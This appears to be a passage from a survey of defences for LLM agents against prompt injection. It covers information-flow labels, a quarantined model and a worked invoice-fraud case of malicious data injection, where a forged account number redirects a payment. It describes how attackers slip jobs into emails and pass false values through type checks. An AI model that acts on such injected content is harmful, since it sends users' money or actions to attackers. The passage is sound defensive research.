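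Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, which tells FIDES's planner about the labels and rules so that it can account for them when planning. This cut requests for user approval by up to nearly half compared with FIDES. The researchers counted requests in runs without attacks and assumed the user would approve each one, so the results don't show whether people would notice a bad request.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but it also covers any job an attacker has added to the email.

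### When the account number itself is false

Suppose the manager asks the accounts agent to pay a scanned invoice from a supplier the company has never paid before. The account number appears only on the invoice, and someone has replaced it with their own. The planner, which never sees the page, uses the quarantined model to extract the total and the account number. The model reads both correctly, and each has the expected type. The planner then makes the payment the manager asked for, but the money goes to the wrong account. The invoice contains no planted instruction, and every step in the plan is legitimate.

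Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, which they distinguish from prompt injection, and give attacker-supplied values in financial transactions as an example. Splitting the agent in two protects the choice of actions, but not the values used in them. Rendering the invoice text as an image doesn't help either, because the invoice contains no injected command. If the payment rule accepts an untrusted account number, the attacker gets the money. If the rule requires a trusted one, the agent can't pay any new supplier by itself, even an honest one.

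Stricter types make little difference. An attacker's account number has the right number of digits and passes any check-digit test, because the account is real. Seip and colleagues argue that even a one-bit answer can mislead a planner, such as a false "yes" to whether the invoice matches an order.

The quarantined model can also introduce a wrong number during conversion by misreading a digit or obeying a planted instruction. Costa and colleagues accept that outside text can manipulate this model, for example into returning an empty summary. Comparing the model's answer with a separate OCR reading could catch many such errors, much as a second caption revealed that the first had been manipulated. But the comparison won't catch a false number printed on the page, because both readings will include it.

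The company therefore needs evidence from outside the invoice. A new supplier has no account on file to compare the account number with, so under SA-CUA's approach the number would stay redacted and the payment would be put on hold. Seip and colleagues describe a similar limit for an agent that is told to buy a laptop meeting some condition but has only the seller's own description to check.

When a clerk has to approve a payment, the provenance record can make the decision easier. A request that shows only an amount and an account number looks much like any other. It could also show that the number came from an outside email, that OCR read it from 4-point type at the foot of the page, and that no company record confirms it. The clerk would then know to check the number with the supplier before paying.
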